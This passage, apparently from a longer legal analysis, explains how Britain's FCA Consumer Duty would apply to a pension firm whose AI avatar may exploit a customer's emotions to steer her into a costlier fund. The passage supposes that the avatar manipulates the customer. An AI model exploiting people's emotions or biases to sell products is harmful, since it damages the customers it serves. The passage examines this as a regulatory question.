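Since July 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has applied its Consumer Duty to products on sale. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. As an example of bad faith, the FCA gives exploiting people's emotions or behavioural biases to create demand for a product. This example is closer to the philosophers' idea of manipulation than anything in the American rules.

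The pension firm would have trouble on several points. It would have to show that its fund offers fair value, although a cheaper one holds the same investments. It must also check that customers understand what it tells them and monitor how they fare. The FCA could therefore demand the kind of evidence that is hardest to obtain in a case under the EU's Article 5, and it would not need to prove that the avatar changed Marta's mind. If the avatar recommended the transfer to her personally, the firm would probably be giving regulated advice, which must be suitable for her.

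It is unclear where emotional engagement becomes exploitation. An avatar that gets people to check their pension, states the fees correctly and recommends no product could well comply with the Duty. If the firm did breach the Duty, Marta could not sue it for the breach, but she could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award compensation. The Duty applies only to firms that the FCA regulates. If the trustees of a workplace scheme ran the avatar themselves, they would mostly answer to The Pensions Regulator instead.
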